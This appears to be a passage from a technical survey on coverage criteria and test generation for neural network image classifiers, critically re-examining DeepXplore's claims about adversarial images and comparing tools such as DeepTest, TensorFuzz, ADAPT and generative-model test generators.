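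Criteria that count neurons, sections or buckets avoid both problems, because an item stays covered once a test has covered it. They also have a fixed maximum. NLC has none, so a tester cannot express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still guide a program that generates tests, which only needs a score it can try to increase. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, helped develop surprise coverage, a competing criterion, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind their objection.

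They also object to how NLC summarises each layer. Suppose two layers each have three neurons, and every neuron has a variance of 4. In the first layer, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the second layer, only the first and third neurons vary together, with a covariance of 2. NLC gives both layers the same score, because the entries of each covariance matrix add up to 16. Kim and colleagues suggest using the matrix's determinant instead, which measures how large a volume the activations spread over. It is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second.

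The determinant would not work for small suites, because it is zero whenever a suite has no more images than the layer has neurons. It is also zero whenever one neuron's activation never changes, as with h3 over the first two images above. Kim and colleagues say it would not solve NLC's other problems either.

A score that adds up the layers can also depend almost entirely on one of them. In every network and dataset that Kim and colleagues tested, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total. They recommend reporting each layer separately, as coverage tools for ordinary software do for each file or function. Separate scores may not settle which of two test suites is more thorough, because one may do better on an early layer and the other on a late one.

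### How quickly the score fills up

Neuron coverage soon almost stops rising as images are added, because a neuron counts as covered once a single image activates it. If a neuron is active on one image in five, the chance that 25 random images all miss it is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%. In a network where every neuron is active at least that often, 25 random images would cover more than 99% of the neurons on average. Raising the activation threshold slows the rise in coverage. If a neuron exceeds the threshold on only one image in 1,000, a suite of 1,000 random images has a 37% chance of missing it.

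Sun and colleagues note that a few training images can be enough for 100% neuron coverage. On LeNet-5, Usman and colleagues reached the highest neuron and top-k coverage with 1,000 images, a tenth of the MNIST test set. Multisection, boundary and strong-activation coverage rose more gradually. On another MNIST network, 800 images of a single digit gave 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, so adding images of the other nine digits could not raise the score.

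Usman and colleagues therefore recommend also recording how many images cover each neuron. This is a good idea, but their published counts look wrong. No count for a single neuron exceeds 255, the largest number that fits in one byte, although the suites contained 800 or 1,000 images. With 1,000 images and ten sections per neuron, the average section should contain about 100 activations, but the paper reports an average of 74 for unaltered images. The counter probably reset to zero after 255.

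Low coverage is also ambiguous, because some neurons may never be active on any realistic image. Usman and colleagues tested a small network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. Its 7,386 test images covered 67.65% of neurons at a threshold of 0, which fits 23 neurons out of 34. Usman and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the test set may be inadequate. But if the training images never activate the other 11 neurons, the network may not use them, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

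### Measuring and reporting coverage

To produce a figure that another tester can reproduce:

1. Save the exact weights, and list the layers you measure. Say whether you include the output layer and whether each filter in a convolutional layer counts as one neuron or as many.
2. Run the training images once and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. Report which images you used and which neurons never became active.
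3. Run the test suite and save the activations. State whether you rescaled them and, if so, whether you did it separately for each image and layer.
4. Calculate neuron coverage at several thresholds, such as 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, because a single threshold can reverse a comparison.
5. Add at least one criterion that saturates more slowly, such as multisection coverage with 1,000 sections, and strong-activation coverage for outputs beyond the training range. Write out the rule you used as well as its name.
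6. Give the number of covered items and the total for each layer, together with how many images cover each item.
7. Plot coverage against the number of images, adding them in several random orders. If the curve is already flat, choose a finer criterion before comparing suites.
8. Compare the suite with randomly chosen clean images, using the same number of images and the same settings for both.

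## How much of the network adversarial images exercise

Pei and colleagues reported that adversarial images cover 52.3% of a system's logic, which they called a small part. A coverage score means little unless it is compared with the score for an equal number of clean images, and in their experiment the two scores were almost the same.

### Where the 52.3% comes from

In a June 2017 draft, Pei and colleagues wrote only that adversarial images cover a small part of a system's logic. They added the 52.3% figure in the final version that September and repeated it in a journal version in November 2019. All three versions cite a later section as evidence, but that section describes the experimental setup. The results are in the section after it, and no table there contains 52.3%.

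The 52.3% figure most likely comes from graphs in the 2017 results, which plot neuron coverage against the activation threshold for three kinds of test. If so, it would be the average coverage for adversarial inputs across the plotted thresholds, though the text doesn't explain the calculation. The journal version leaves out these graphs.

If the average includes all fifteen networks, even the word "images" is misleading. Six of the networks detect malware in PDF files or Android apps, and three more steer a car. Only the six for MNIST and ImageNet are image classifiers.

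### Equal numbers of three kinds of test

For the graphs, Pei and colleagues compared three test suites for each network. Each suite was 1% the size of the original test set, or 100 images for MNIST. The first came from DeepXplore's generator, which alters inputs to activate new neurons and make several networks give different outputs. The second contained adversarial inputs made with FGSM, the single-step attack. The third was a random selection from the test set.

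On average, the generator's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the random test inputs and 33.2% more than the adversarial ones. The 1.2-point gap between these figures means that the adversarial inputs covered slightly more neurons than the random ones. Pei and colleagues, discussing related work, describe the coverage of adversarial images as "similar to the randomly selected test inputs". The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that adversarial images exercise less of a network than ordinary images do. It shows that the generator succeeded in raising coverage, as it was built to do, but the comparison favoured it because Pei and colleagues had chosen its settings partly to maximise coverage.

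They also conclude that adversarial images cannot expose different types of error because their coverage is low. By that reasoning, ordinary test images cannot expose them either. The argument also depends on higher-coverage tests exposing more kinds of error, which Harel-Canada and colleagues dispute.

### Percentages or percentage points

"34.4% more" could mean 34.4 percentage points or about a third more neurons. Talk slides by Pei and colleagues help settle this because they give coverage for each dataset before and after using the generator. The first column of figures below is the three networks' average score on ten random test inputs at a threshold of 0.75, from the 2017 paper.

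| Dataset | Ten random test inputs | Starting figure on the slides | Generator's figure on the slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30.5% | 30.5% | 70% |
| ImageNet | 1.0% | 1% | 69% |
| Driving | 3.2% | 3.2% | 59% |
| PDF malware | 18.1% | 18% | 70% |
| Android malware | 18.5% | 18.5% | 40% |

On the slides, average coverage across the datasets rises from 14.2% to 61.6%, an increase of 47 percentage points. Pei and colleagues describe this as "50% more neuron coverage", which must mean percentage points, because the relative increase is over 300%. The paper's 34.4% and 33.2% are probably percentage points too. Where ordinary tests cover only 1% of the neurons, even a small absolute gain is a large relative one, so an average of relative gains would probably be far above 34%.

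Pei and colleagues present the starting figures as the coverage of random and adversarial tests together. But on all five datasets the figures match those for ten random inputs, so the slides don't seem to include a separate measurement for adversarial images.

Whether the two gains are percentage points or relative increases makes little difference to the main comparison, assuming the 52.3% for adversarial inputs is an average over the same networks and thresholds as the gains. If they are percentage points, the generator's inputs averaged 85.5% and random test inputs 51.1%. If they are relative increases, the figures are 69.7% and 51.8%. Either way, the random test inputs come within about one point of the adversarial ones, and another random selection might close or reverse that gap.

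### The number of images behind a score

The 52.3% also depends on how small the suites were. Pei and colleagues measured coverage for the full MNIST test set at a threshold of 0.75, and we can compare that result with their figures for ten images.

| Network | Ten random test images | All 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 32.7% | 57.7% |
| LeNet-4 | 33.1% | 76.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 25.7% | 83.6% |

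On LeNet-5, using a thousand times as many images more than tripled the coverage score. On LeNet-1, all 10,000 digits covered 30 of 52 neurons, or 57.7%, so if 52.3% is a small part of a network, the full test set doesn't cover much more of this one. The full PDF test set covered every neuron in all three of its networks, while ten files had covered under 20%. A tester therefore can't infer from the score for 100 adversarial digits how much 10,000 of them would cover.

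### Why an attack might leave neurons unused

There are still good reasons to expect a small perturbation to activate few new neurons. One is that the L-infinity budget limits how much the first layer can change. If the absolute values of a first-layer neuron's weights add up to W, changing each pixel by at most ε changes the neuron's weighted sum by at most εW.

In the four-pixel network, W is 3 for h1 and h2 and 2 for h3 and h4. At the first clean image, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.44), the sums inside h3 and h4 are −0.5 and −0.44. A budget of 0.03 can raise each sum by at most 0.06, so no attack from this image can switch either neuron on. Switching on h4, which is closer to zero, would take a budget of more than 0.22.

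The limit gets looser in later layers. If W is 5 for every neuron, a budget of 0.03 allows a change of 0.15 in the first layer, 0.75 in the second and 3.75 in the third. Real changes are usually smaller than these worst cases, but an attack searches for a perturbation whose effects add up, and it must change the last layer enough to alter the label. The budget therefore explains why an attack would activate few new neurons in early layers, but explains much less about late ones.

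An attack also gets no reward for activating unused neurons, because its loss depends only on the network's outputs. An experiment by Pei and colleagues suggests that this does not explain the generator's advantage. They ran the generator on 2,000 MNIST images with and without its reward for activating new neurons, and measured coverage at a threshold of 0.25.

| Run | Coverage without the reward | Coverage with the reward |
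|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

The reward added about 1.2 percentage points, which is small next to the generator's average advantage of 33.2 over adversarial inputs. Without the reward, the generator still searched for images on which the networks disagree, and it could make visible changes in brightness to find them. The freedom to make large changes therefore explains the advantage better than the reward does. The evidence is limited, because this experiment used only MNIST and started from many more images than the other comparison. With 2,000 images, the suite had probably already covered most of the easily activated neurons, which left little for the reward to add.

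Many attacks also stop as soon as the label changes, while the image is still close to the boundary. Minimum-norm attacks do this, as do versions of PGD that return the first error they find. Stopping early can't explain the DeepXplore result, because FGSM takes one step of fixed size, even if a shorter one would have changed the label.

The choice of clean images may matter most. Each adversarial image stays close to the clean image it came from, so the suite starts with roughly the coverage of its clean images. If those are typical test images, the adversarial images should cover about as much of the network as typical test images do, which is what the comparison showed.

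An attack that starts from a different image can exercise other neurons. The image (0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) activates h3 at 0.2, and the network labels it A with a margin of 0.3. Changing each pixel by slightly more than 0.03 makes the margin negative and raises h3 to about 0.26. Here the attack exercises h3 because the clean image already activated it.

### Two errors in the four-pixel network

FGSM turned the first clean image into (0.47, 0.47, 0.53, 0.47), which the network labels B. The same hidden neurons are active for both images. The attack only lowers h1 by 0.09 and raises h2 by 0.09, to 1.47.

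The image (1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2) is far outside the budget. Its h1 is 2.1, h2 is 0.6, h3 is 0.4 and h4 is zero, so the margin is 2.1 − 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.1 and the network labels it B. If a person labels it A, this is also an error.

| Suite | Neurons covered at t = 0 | Neurons covered at t = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First clean image | h1, h2 | h1 |
| First clean image and its adversarial version | h1, h2 | h1, h2 |
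| First clean image and the distant image | h1, h2, h3 | h1 |

Only the distant image raises coverage at a threshold of 0, and only the adversarial image raises it at 1.4. A tester could judge either image the more thorough test, depending on the threshold.

The errors have different causes. In the adversarial image, h1 and h2 are almost equal, so a small change can reverse their order. In the distant image, h1 exceeds h2 by 1.5, but h3, with a weight of −4, more than cancels this difference. Retraining the network until the first clean image withstood every change of up to 0.03 could leave the second error in place. This is the strongest argument for the DeepXplore claim. When h3 is zero, its weight has no effect, so an attack that never activates h3 can't show that the weight is wrong.

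But the extra coverage at a threshold of 1.4 doesn't depend on the adversarial image being misclassified. Raising every pixel of the first clean image by 0.01 takes h2 to 1.41, so h2 is also covered at that threshold, but the margin stays at 0.12 and the label is still A.

### How much two images share

Pei and colleagues measured how many active neurons two images share in LeNet-5, using 100 pairs of images of the same digit and 100 pairs of different digits. Images of the same digit shared 74.2 of about 84 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared 45.9.

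Suppose an attack alters a 3 until LeNet-5 labels it 5. If the network still processed the image much as it processes other 3s, the image would activate about 10 neurons that the clean 3 did not. If the network processed it like a typical 5, it would activate about 38. None of the pairs in the experiment included an adversarial image, so the results don't show which figure is closer. A tester can find out by counting how many activated neurons each clean image shares with its adversarial version, using the activations already saved for measuring coverage.

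The altered 3 would add even fewer than 38 neurons to the coverage of a suite that contains ordinary 5s, because those 5s already cover the neurons that 5s typically activate. If LeNet-5 processed the altered 3 exactly like one of those 5s, the image would add nothing to neuron coverage, even though its activations would be very different from those of the clean 3.

The overlap figures also help explain why coverage rises slowly once a suite contains every digit. If each image activated a random 84 of LeNet-5's 268 neurons, two images would share about 26. Images of different digits share 45.9, so many neurons must respond to digits in general.

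These counts can't be combined with the coverage figures at a threshold of 0.75. At that threshold, ten random images together covered 25.7% of LeNet-5, or about 69 neurons, fewer than the 84 that a single image activates in the overlap experiment. That experiment must therefore have used a lower threshold or scaled the activations differently.

### Paths through the layers

Studies that follow adversarial images through a network's layers find larger changes than neuron coverage detects. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, the clean and adversarial images lay in different linear pieces, so at least one ReLU neuron switched on or off between them. So when the label changes in a real network, the network's internal behavior usually changes more than it does in the four-pixel example.

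The choice of attack may also matter. The DeepXplore comparison used a single-step attack, and Gorton and Lewis found that a multi-step attack activated far more features in ResNet18. A multi-step attack might therefore have covered more neurons, although the number of active neurons need not rise as much as the number of active features.

*DeepProv*, a 2025 system for analysing and repairing networks, represents how a network processes an input as a graph of neurons and their connections. Comparing the graphs of clean and adversarial images helps to choose which neurons and connections to change to make the network more robust. Two images can have different graphs even if other images in the suite have already activated every neuron in both graphs.

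Neuron coverage misses this kind of difference because it counts neurons one at a time. Pei and colleagues motivate their own method with an example that shows the problem. They imagine a network that tells faces from cars, with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects the colour red. The network might mislabel a clown as a car because clowns have red noses, and ordinary tests would almost never include such a picture. But an ordinary face and a red car are enough to cover both neurons, even if no test combines a nose with the colour red.

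Criteria for connections between layers can detect some of these differences. In the four-pixel network, changing the first clean image to its adversarial version doesn't switch any hidden neuron on or off, but it changes the values of h1 and h2 and reverses the sign of the margin. If the tester counts a change of 0.09 as substantial, these changes satisfy the value-sign criterion of Sun and colleagues for both neurons. By that criterion, the adversarial image is a useful addition, although it doesn't increase neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.

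### Adversarial suites with high scores

Several groups have reported that adversarial images raise coverage. In DeepGauge, Ma and colleagues introduced finer coverage criteria and measured the coverage of the standard test sets, then added images from several attacks. Coverage rose, including on the criteria that count activations outside the range seen in training.

Part of any such increase comes from the larger number of images. Adding images can't lower coverage under these criteria, so a fair comparison would add the same number of new clean images instead. But the number of images is a poor explanation for activations beyond the training range. On the full MNIST test set, LeNet-5's activations exceeded hardly any of their upper training limits, so a few thousand more clean images would probably not push them past many others.

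Adversarial images also tend to get high surprise scores, as the 2019 paper that introduced surprise adequacy reported, which fits with the studies of internal paths. This may not hold for every attack. Tramèr and colleagues fooled a detector by matching the logits of an ordinary image, and an attacker could try to lower the surprise score in the same way, by matching activations in earlier layers.

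In a broader comparison in 2023, Yuan and colleagues, who developed the NLC criterion, found that many of the criteria they tested ranked suites of adversarial images above the clean test set. They also made suites of perturbed images that the network still classified correctly. Most of the criteria ranked 1,000 of these above 10,000 clean images.

The second result can't be an effect of suite size, because the clean suite was ten times larger. The criteria were responding to unusual activations, as the four-pixel network's coverage did at a threshold of 1.4 when every pixel became slightly brighter. Yuan and colleagues had their own criterion to promote, but their result means that a high coverage score isn't evidence that a suite exposes errors, since the perturbed images caused none.

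### How both findings can be true

An adversarial image can produce a combination of activations that no training image does. Suppose two neurons have activations of (1, 0) or (0, 1) on every training image, and an adversarial image gives (1, 1). If the test suite already contains a clean image of each type, the adversarial image doesn't increase neuron coverage at any threshold. It doesn't increase multisection coverage either, because each neuron has already output a 1. But its activations are at a distance of 1 from those of the nearest training image, so a surprise score based on distance would be high.

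Finer criteria can also let very small changes in activation raise the score. In the earlier example, the training ranges of h1 and h2 each run from 0 to 2. If every range is divided into 5 sections, the adversarial image's activations fall in the same sections as the clean image's, so the two images together score 4 of 20, the same as the clean image alone. With 100 sections, the same perturbation moves h1 and h2 each into a new section, and the score rises from 4 to 6 of 400.

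DeepXplore's scaling of activations can hide changes that other criteria record. An attack might double every output in a layer that DeepXplore rescales, from 0, 1, 2 and 4 to 0, 2, 4 and 8. The rescaled values would be 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 both times, so neuron coverage would not change at any threshold. Strong-activation coverage would record the new value of 8 if the last neuron's highest output in training had been 4.

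The DeepXplore result and the later ones don't contradict each other. DeepXplore used a single-step attack and found that adversarial images activated about as many neurons above a threshold as the same number of ordinary images did. Later work measured how far activations lay from those on the training data, or divided activation ranges more finely, and often used stronger attacks. None of these experiments supports the claim that adversarial images cover less of a network than clean images, and in the later ones they often covered more.

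### Separating the effect of the attack

To measure what an attack adds to coverage, a tester should save the clean images it started from and compare their coverage with the adversarial versions' coverage. This removes the effect of choosing different clean images, which could easily be larger than a gap of about one percentage point.

To measure how much coverage adversarial images add, a tester can add them to a set of clean images, and separately add the same number of new clean images to the original set. If coverage rises equally in both cases, the adversarial images contributed no more than extra clean images would. If the original set already covers nearly every neuron, neither addition can raise coverage much, and the tester may need a finer criterion or a higher threshold to see a difference.

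Another useful control is images with perturbations of the same size that don't change the label. Random noise may be too weak a control, so a better choice is to turn each adversarial perturbation upside down, as Elsayed and colleagues did. If these images produce as much coverage as the adversarial ones, coverage reflects the perturbation rather than the error.

The tester should make each comparison layer by layer and with more than one attack. If the budget limits new activations, the adversarial images should activate few new neurons in the first layers and more in later ones. A single figure for the whole network would hide this, because a large early layer that barely changes can outweigh a small late layer in which almost every activation is new.

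## Generating tests that reach more of the network

Test generators that are allowed to change an image visibly can activate neurons that small perturbations do not, but the image's original label may no longer be correct. These methods therefore depend as much on their oracle, the means of judging whether the network's output is correct, as on how they search for new images.

### DeepXplore's procedure

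DeepXplore uses several networks for the same task as its oracle. The search starts from a clean image, called the seed, to which all the networks give the same label. If they disagree about an altered version, at least one of them is wrong, provided that the altered image still has exactly one correct label. Nobody has to label any image. In outline, the procedure is:

```
for each seed x, starting again when the seeds run out:
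    c = the class that all the networks give x
    d = one of the networks, chosen at random
    repeat:
        pick a neuron in each network that no saved test has activated
        objective = the other networks' probabilities of c, added up
                    − λ1 · d's probability of c
                    + λ2 · the outputs of the picked neurons, added up
        g = gradient of the objective at x
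        adjust g to obey the image constraint
        x = x + s · g
        if d and the other networks give x different labels:
            save x, record which neurons it activates, end this loop
    if coverage has reached the target: return the saved tests
```

Each step changes the image to increase the objective, which lowers network d's confidence in class c, keeps the other networks' confidence high, and raises the outputs of the inactive neurons. A larger λ1 puts more weight on changing d's answer and less on preserving the others'. A larger λ2 puts more weight on activating new neurons and less on making the networks disagree. For the image networks, Pei and colleagues mostly used λ1 = 1, λ2 = 0.1, a step size s of 10 and an activation threshold of 0. The published inner loop has no limit on the number of steps, so a tester should add one. Pei and colleagues stopped after 1,000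 steps in one of their experiments.

The constraint keeps the altered image realistic. They used three:

- **Lighting:** every pixel changes by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of the average gradient.
- **One rectangle:** only the pixels inside a single rectangle change, as if something blocked part of the camera.
- **Many small rectangles:** small patches can only get darker, like dirt on a lens.

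### One step by hand

We need a second network to run the procedure on the four-pixel network. Its margin for class A is h1 − h2, so it lacks h3 and h4. Both networks give the image (0.8, 0.35, 0.6, 0.6) a margin of 0.15 and label it A.

Suppose the search is meant to change the four-pixel network's answer. Near this image h3 and h4 are off, so the two networks give identical outputs. With λ1 = 1, the two probability terms cancel, and only the coverage term can move the image. If the coverage term targets h3, the sum inside that neuron is x1 − x2 − 0.5 = −0.05, with a gradient of (1, −1, 0, 0). With λ2 = 0.1 and s = 1, one step gives (0.9, 0.25, 0.6, 0.6). This raises h3 to 0.15, and the margin is now −0.35 for the four-pixel network and 0.25 for the other. The networks disagree, and if the correct label is A, the step has found an error that depends on h3. This is the best case for the coverage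 term, because activating a new neuron was the only way to separate the two networks.

The calculation used h3's sum before ReLU, but the published objective uses the neuron's output. ReLU keeps that output at zero for every image close to the seed, so its gradient is zero and the search would not move. At a threshold of 0, without rescaling, every inactive ReLU neuron whose sum is below zero also has a zero gradient. For the coverage term to work, a tester should therefore use the sum before ReLU.

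Whether h3 can be switched on also depends on the constraint. A lighting change alters x1 and x2 by the same amount, so it can never switch h3 on, but a rectangle over those two pixels allows the step above.

### What DeepXplore found

From 2,000 seeds per network, the generator found 827 to 1,968 disagreements for the three MNIST networks and 1,969 to 1,996 for the three ImageNet networks. Pei and colleagues call these disagreements erroneous behaviours, but they did not have people label the images.

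Pei and colleagues also measured how long the generator took to reach 100% neuron coverage. It needed about 7 seconds and 9 seeds for the MNIST networks, and about 44 seconds and 35 seeds for the ImageNet ones. These figures leave out fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. In VGG-16, one of the ImageNet networks, those layers have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons, or 62% of the 14,888 they counted, so the 100% figure applies only to the other 38%.

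Adding the coverage term (λ2 = 1 instead of 0) reduced the number of disagreements the generator found in three MNIST runs, from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658, a fall of 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues accept this because many disagreements may share one cause, and they report that diversity rose in the same runs, from 237.9 to 283.3, from 194.6 to 253.2 and from 170.8 to 182.7.

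Their measure of diversity is the average L1 distance, or total pixel change, between each generated image and its own seed, not between generated images. These runs allowed only lighting changes, so a higher score means larger changes in brightness. In the first run, the average change rose from about 0.30 to 0.36 per pixel, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1. This increase is weak evidence that the coverage term helped find more kinds of error.

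Pei and colleagues then added 100 generated images to the 60,000 MNIST training images, labelled them by majority vote among the networks, and trained for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of adversarial or randomly chosen images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), who introduced *RobOT*, a method that combines testing with retraining, point out that such evaluations measure accuracy on a validation set, not robustness. The gain therefore doesn't show that the retrained networks would withstand an attack better.

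### Errors that all the networks share

DeepXplore cannot find an error that every network makes. Pei and colleagues think such errors are rare because most networks are built and trained independently. If three networks each misclassified 1% of images, and their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong on one image in a million. But errors are related when networks learn from similar images, which is why adversarial examples often transfer between them. The majority can also be wrong, and retraining on its votes would then teach the error to the network that disagreed.

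An objective that rewards disagreement between networks probably favours errors peculiar to one of them. Nakkiran's attack also changed one network's classification while leaving the others' unchanged, and hardly any of his images fooled a newly trained network. Disagreement is therefore an unreliable way to find weaknesses common to a whole class of networks.

The networks must also differ enough for the search to find an input on which they disagree. When Pei and colleagues compared two copies of LeNet-1 whose training sets differed by one image, the search found no such input within 1,000 steps. When the training sets differed by 100 images, it took 616 steps on average, and with 10,000 it took 257.

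### Transformations that should not change the answer

A tester can check a single network against its own answers if the tester knows how those answers should respond to a change in the input. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied it to networks that steer a car. It altered road photographs with rain, fog, blur, rotation and changes in brightness, none of which should make the car steer very differently.

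Several slightly different steering angles can be safe, so requiring exactly the same angle would raise many false alarms. Tian and colleagues therefore allowed a deviation that depended on the network's average error on the original photographs. A larger allowance reduces false alarms but misses more real errors. The rule is simpler for an image classifier, because the label should stay the same.

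DeepTest combines image transformations by greedy search, keeping those that activate new neurons. It found thousands of erroneous behaviours in three networks from a public self-driving competition. Unlike DeepXplore, it can find an error that all the networks share, if the error appears only after the transformation. If a network makes the same steering error before and after rain is added to the image, the test passes.

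### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing is an old method for testing software. A program feeds randomly altered inputs to the software and keeps those that trigger new behaviour. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapted fuzzing to neural networks. The tool keeps a collection of inputs, picks one, alters it at random and records the network's activations. If these are far enough from the nearest activations already recorded, the tool adds the new input to the collection. A separate rule checks every input for a fault.

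In the four-pixel network, the first clean image has activations (1.5, 1.38, 0, 0) and its FGSM version has (1.41, 1.47, 0, 0), a distance of 0.13. The image (1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2) has activations (2.1, 0.6, 0.4, 0), which are 1.06 from the clean image's. If the required distance is 0.5, TensorFuzz discards the adversarial image as a starting point and keeps the other one. It finds nearest neighbours approximately, because exact searches become slow as the collection grows.

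TensorFuzz's best results concern faults that can be detected without human labels. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), it beat random search at finding inputs that make a network return NaN, the value a computer uses for an undefined result, and it also found inputs on which a 32-bit network and its 16-bit copy disagree. The oracle is a check for NaN in the first case and the 32-bit network in the second. Small adversarial perturbations would not normally reveal an undefined result, because attacks are designed to produce wrong labels.

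DeepHunter, a fuzzer from 2019, can use DeepGauge's finer criteria, such as multisection and boundary coverage. It gives each altered image the label of its seed image and restricts the alterations to ones that should preserve that label. Its developers reported that up to 98% of the altered images were still valid.

### Choosing neurons during the test

Generators that follow gradients need a rule for choosing which neurons to activate. DeepXplore picks neurons that have never been active. DLFuzz, a later tool that needs only one network, has four fixed rules, such as preferring neurons with large weights. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) found that no fixed rule worked well on every network. The paper's tool, ADAPT, learns a rule during the test.

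ADAPT describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no properties, such as whether it lies in the last quarter of the layers or has ever been active. A selection rule gives each property a weight, scores each neuron by adding up the weights of the properties that apply, and selects the ten highest-scoring neurons. ADAPT tries 100 random rules and keeps those that together covered the most neurons. It then makes new rules by mixing the weights of two good ones and adding a little noise, and repeats this until time runs out. The oracle is the seed's known label, which ADAPT also applies to images that stay close to the seed.

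Each tool had 10 minutes per seed on the small networks and an hour on the large ones. The table covers only the runs where the goal was neuron coverage, and it counts each combination of seed and wrong label once.

| Tool or rule | LeNet-5: wrong labels | LeNet-5: seeds with an error | VGG-19: wrong labels | VGG-19: seeds with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 109 | 20 of 20 | 265 | 10 of 10 |
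| DLFuzz, three rules in turn | 45 | 18 of 20 | 100 | 9 of 10 |
| DLFuzz, its best single rule | 4 | 4 of 20 | 9 | 8 of 10 |
| Random neurons | 39 | 17 of 20 | 56 | 6 of 10 |
| DeepXplore's rule | 37 | 17 of 20 | 25 | 5 of 10 |
| TensorFuzz | 0 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

Counting every misclassified image would be misleading. DLFuzz's best single rule produced 4,713 misclassified images per seed on VGG-19, nearly as many as ADAPT's 5,301, but DLFuzz's images had only 9 different wrong labels across all ten seeds. ADAPT also covered 67.8% of VGG-19, while the next best tool covered 49.5%. TensorFuzz found no errors, probably because small random changes rarely alter a label.

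DeepXplore's rule for choosing neurons did no better than random choice, and on VGG-19 it did much worse. On that network, ADAPT learned to avoid neurons that had never been active. Both results fit the zero-gradient problem in the worked example. Lee and colleagues tested DeepXplore's rule on one network at a time, without its search for disagreement between networks, so the results don't measure DeepXplore as a whole. The study also left out ordinary attacks such as PGD, so it doesn't show whether pursuing coverage finds more varied errors than attacking each wrong class in turn.

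*Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) selects neurons by their effect on the network's loss instead of by their activation. The researchers add slight noise to an image and estimate each neuron's share of the resulting change in loss by comparing results with that neuron on and off, in various combinations with other neurons. They report finding about 1.2 times as many errors from adversarial inputs as earlier tools did.

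### Natural corruptions

A tester can also test a network broadly with a fixed list of changes to the images, without looking inside the network. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. They include noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy image compression. Every photograph keeps its original label, and every network gets the same images, so laboratories can compare results.

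Hendrycks and Dietterich's main finding was that corrupting images raised error rates by roughly as much for ResNet classifiers as for AlexNet, even though the ResNets were much more accurate on clean images. Suppose an old network misclassifies 40% of clean images and 75% of corrupted ones, while a new network misclassifies 25% and 60%. The new network makes fewer errors on corrupted images, but corruption adds 35 percentage points to both networks' error rates.

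ImageNet-C measures average performance under changes that might occur in camera images, whereas an attack searches for the worst case. ImageNet-C's images are not adapted to the network being tested, so a network can do well on every corruption in the benchmark and still fail on one outside it.

### Test images from generative models

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) argues that tests that change pixels give little information about how a network responds when a meaningful feature varies, because they usually leave the image's meaning unchanged. Generative models can vary those features. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds an image from the list. Changing one number slightly might alter the slant of a digit or the shape of an animal's ears. A generative adversarial network (GAN) also turns a list of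 numbers into an image, and is trained to produce images that a second network, which separates real images from generated ones, classifies as real. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many steps.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and Stocco, 2024) compared all three on five classification tasks, with 364 human evaluations. VAEs were good enough for simple images such as MNIST digits, but on ImageNet, diffusion models produced more images that were both valid and misclassified.

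Diffusion-based generators usually need a special dataset to learn which features to control. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) introduces HyNeA, which avoids the need for this dataset by adapting a small extra network to each image. The paper reports that HyNeA's tests reveal more informative failures than those from earlier generative methods.

In all these methods, the expected answer is either the starting image's label or the class the tester asked the model to draw, but the finished image may not match that label or class.

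### How many generated tests are valid

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic (a tool that searches for inputs that satisfy a coverage criterion). They trained a VAE on the same data as the networks and counted a test as invalid if its image was unlikely under the VAE. On average, 42% of the tests were invalid. For DeepXplore on MNIST, the share was above 90% when the constraint was a single rectangle and below 1% when it was many small ones.

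Invalid images also inflated coverage. On LeNet-1, the first 100 valid DeepXplore tests covered 36 of 52 neurons, and adding the first 100 invalid ones raised this to 42. Maximizing coverage can therefore lead a generator to produce unrealistic images.

Dola and colleagues added the VAE's estimate to DeepXplore's objective so that the search favoured likely images. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They used the same VAE to check validity, so although every test the method generates passes that check, a person might still consider some invalid.

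Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to label tests from five generators. People accepted 81% of DeepXplore's MNIST images, while the automatic checkers accepted only 35%. The checkers rejected many easily readable digits because the background was not completely black. The 42% figure therefore probably overstates how many tests are useless. But on ImageNet, the checkers wrongly accepted images that people saw as meaningless patchworks.

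An image can be recognisable but show a different digit from the original. In the table, the estimated share of real errors is therefore the share of images that people recognised multiplied by the share of those that kept the original label.

| Generator | How it changes the image | Real errors, MNIST | Real errors, SVHN | Real errors, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 75% | 61% | 85% |
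| DLFuzz | Pixels | 99% | 48% | 95% |
| Sinvad | Numbers inside a VAE or GAN | 58% | 8% | 50% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a GAN | 53% | 37% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | Curves that trace the digit | 93% | 5% | Not tested |

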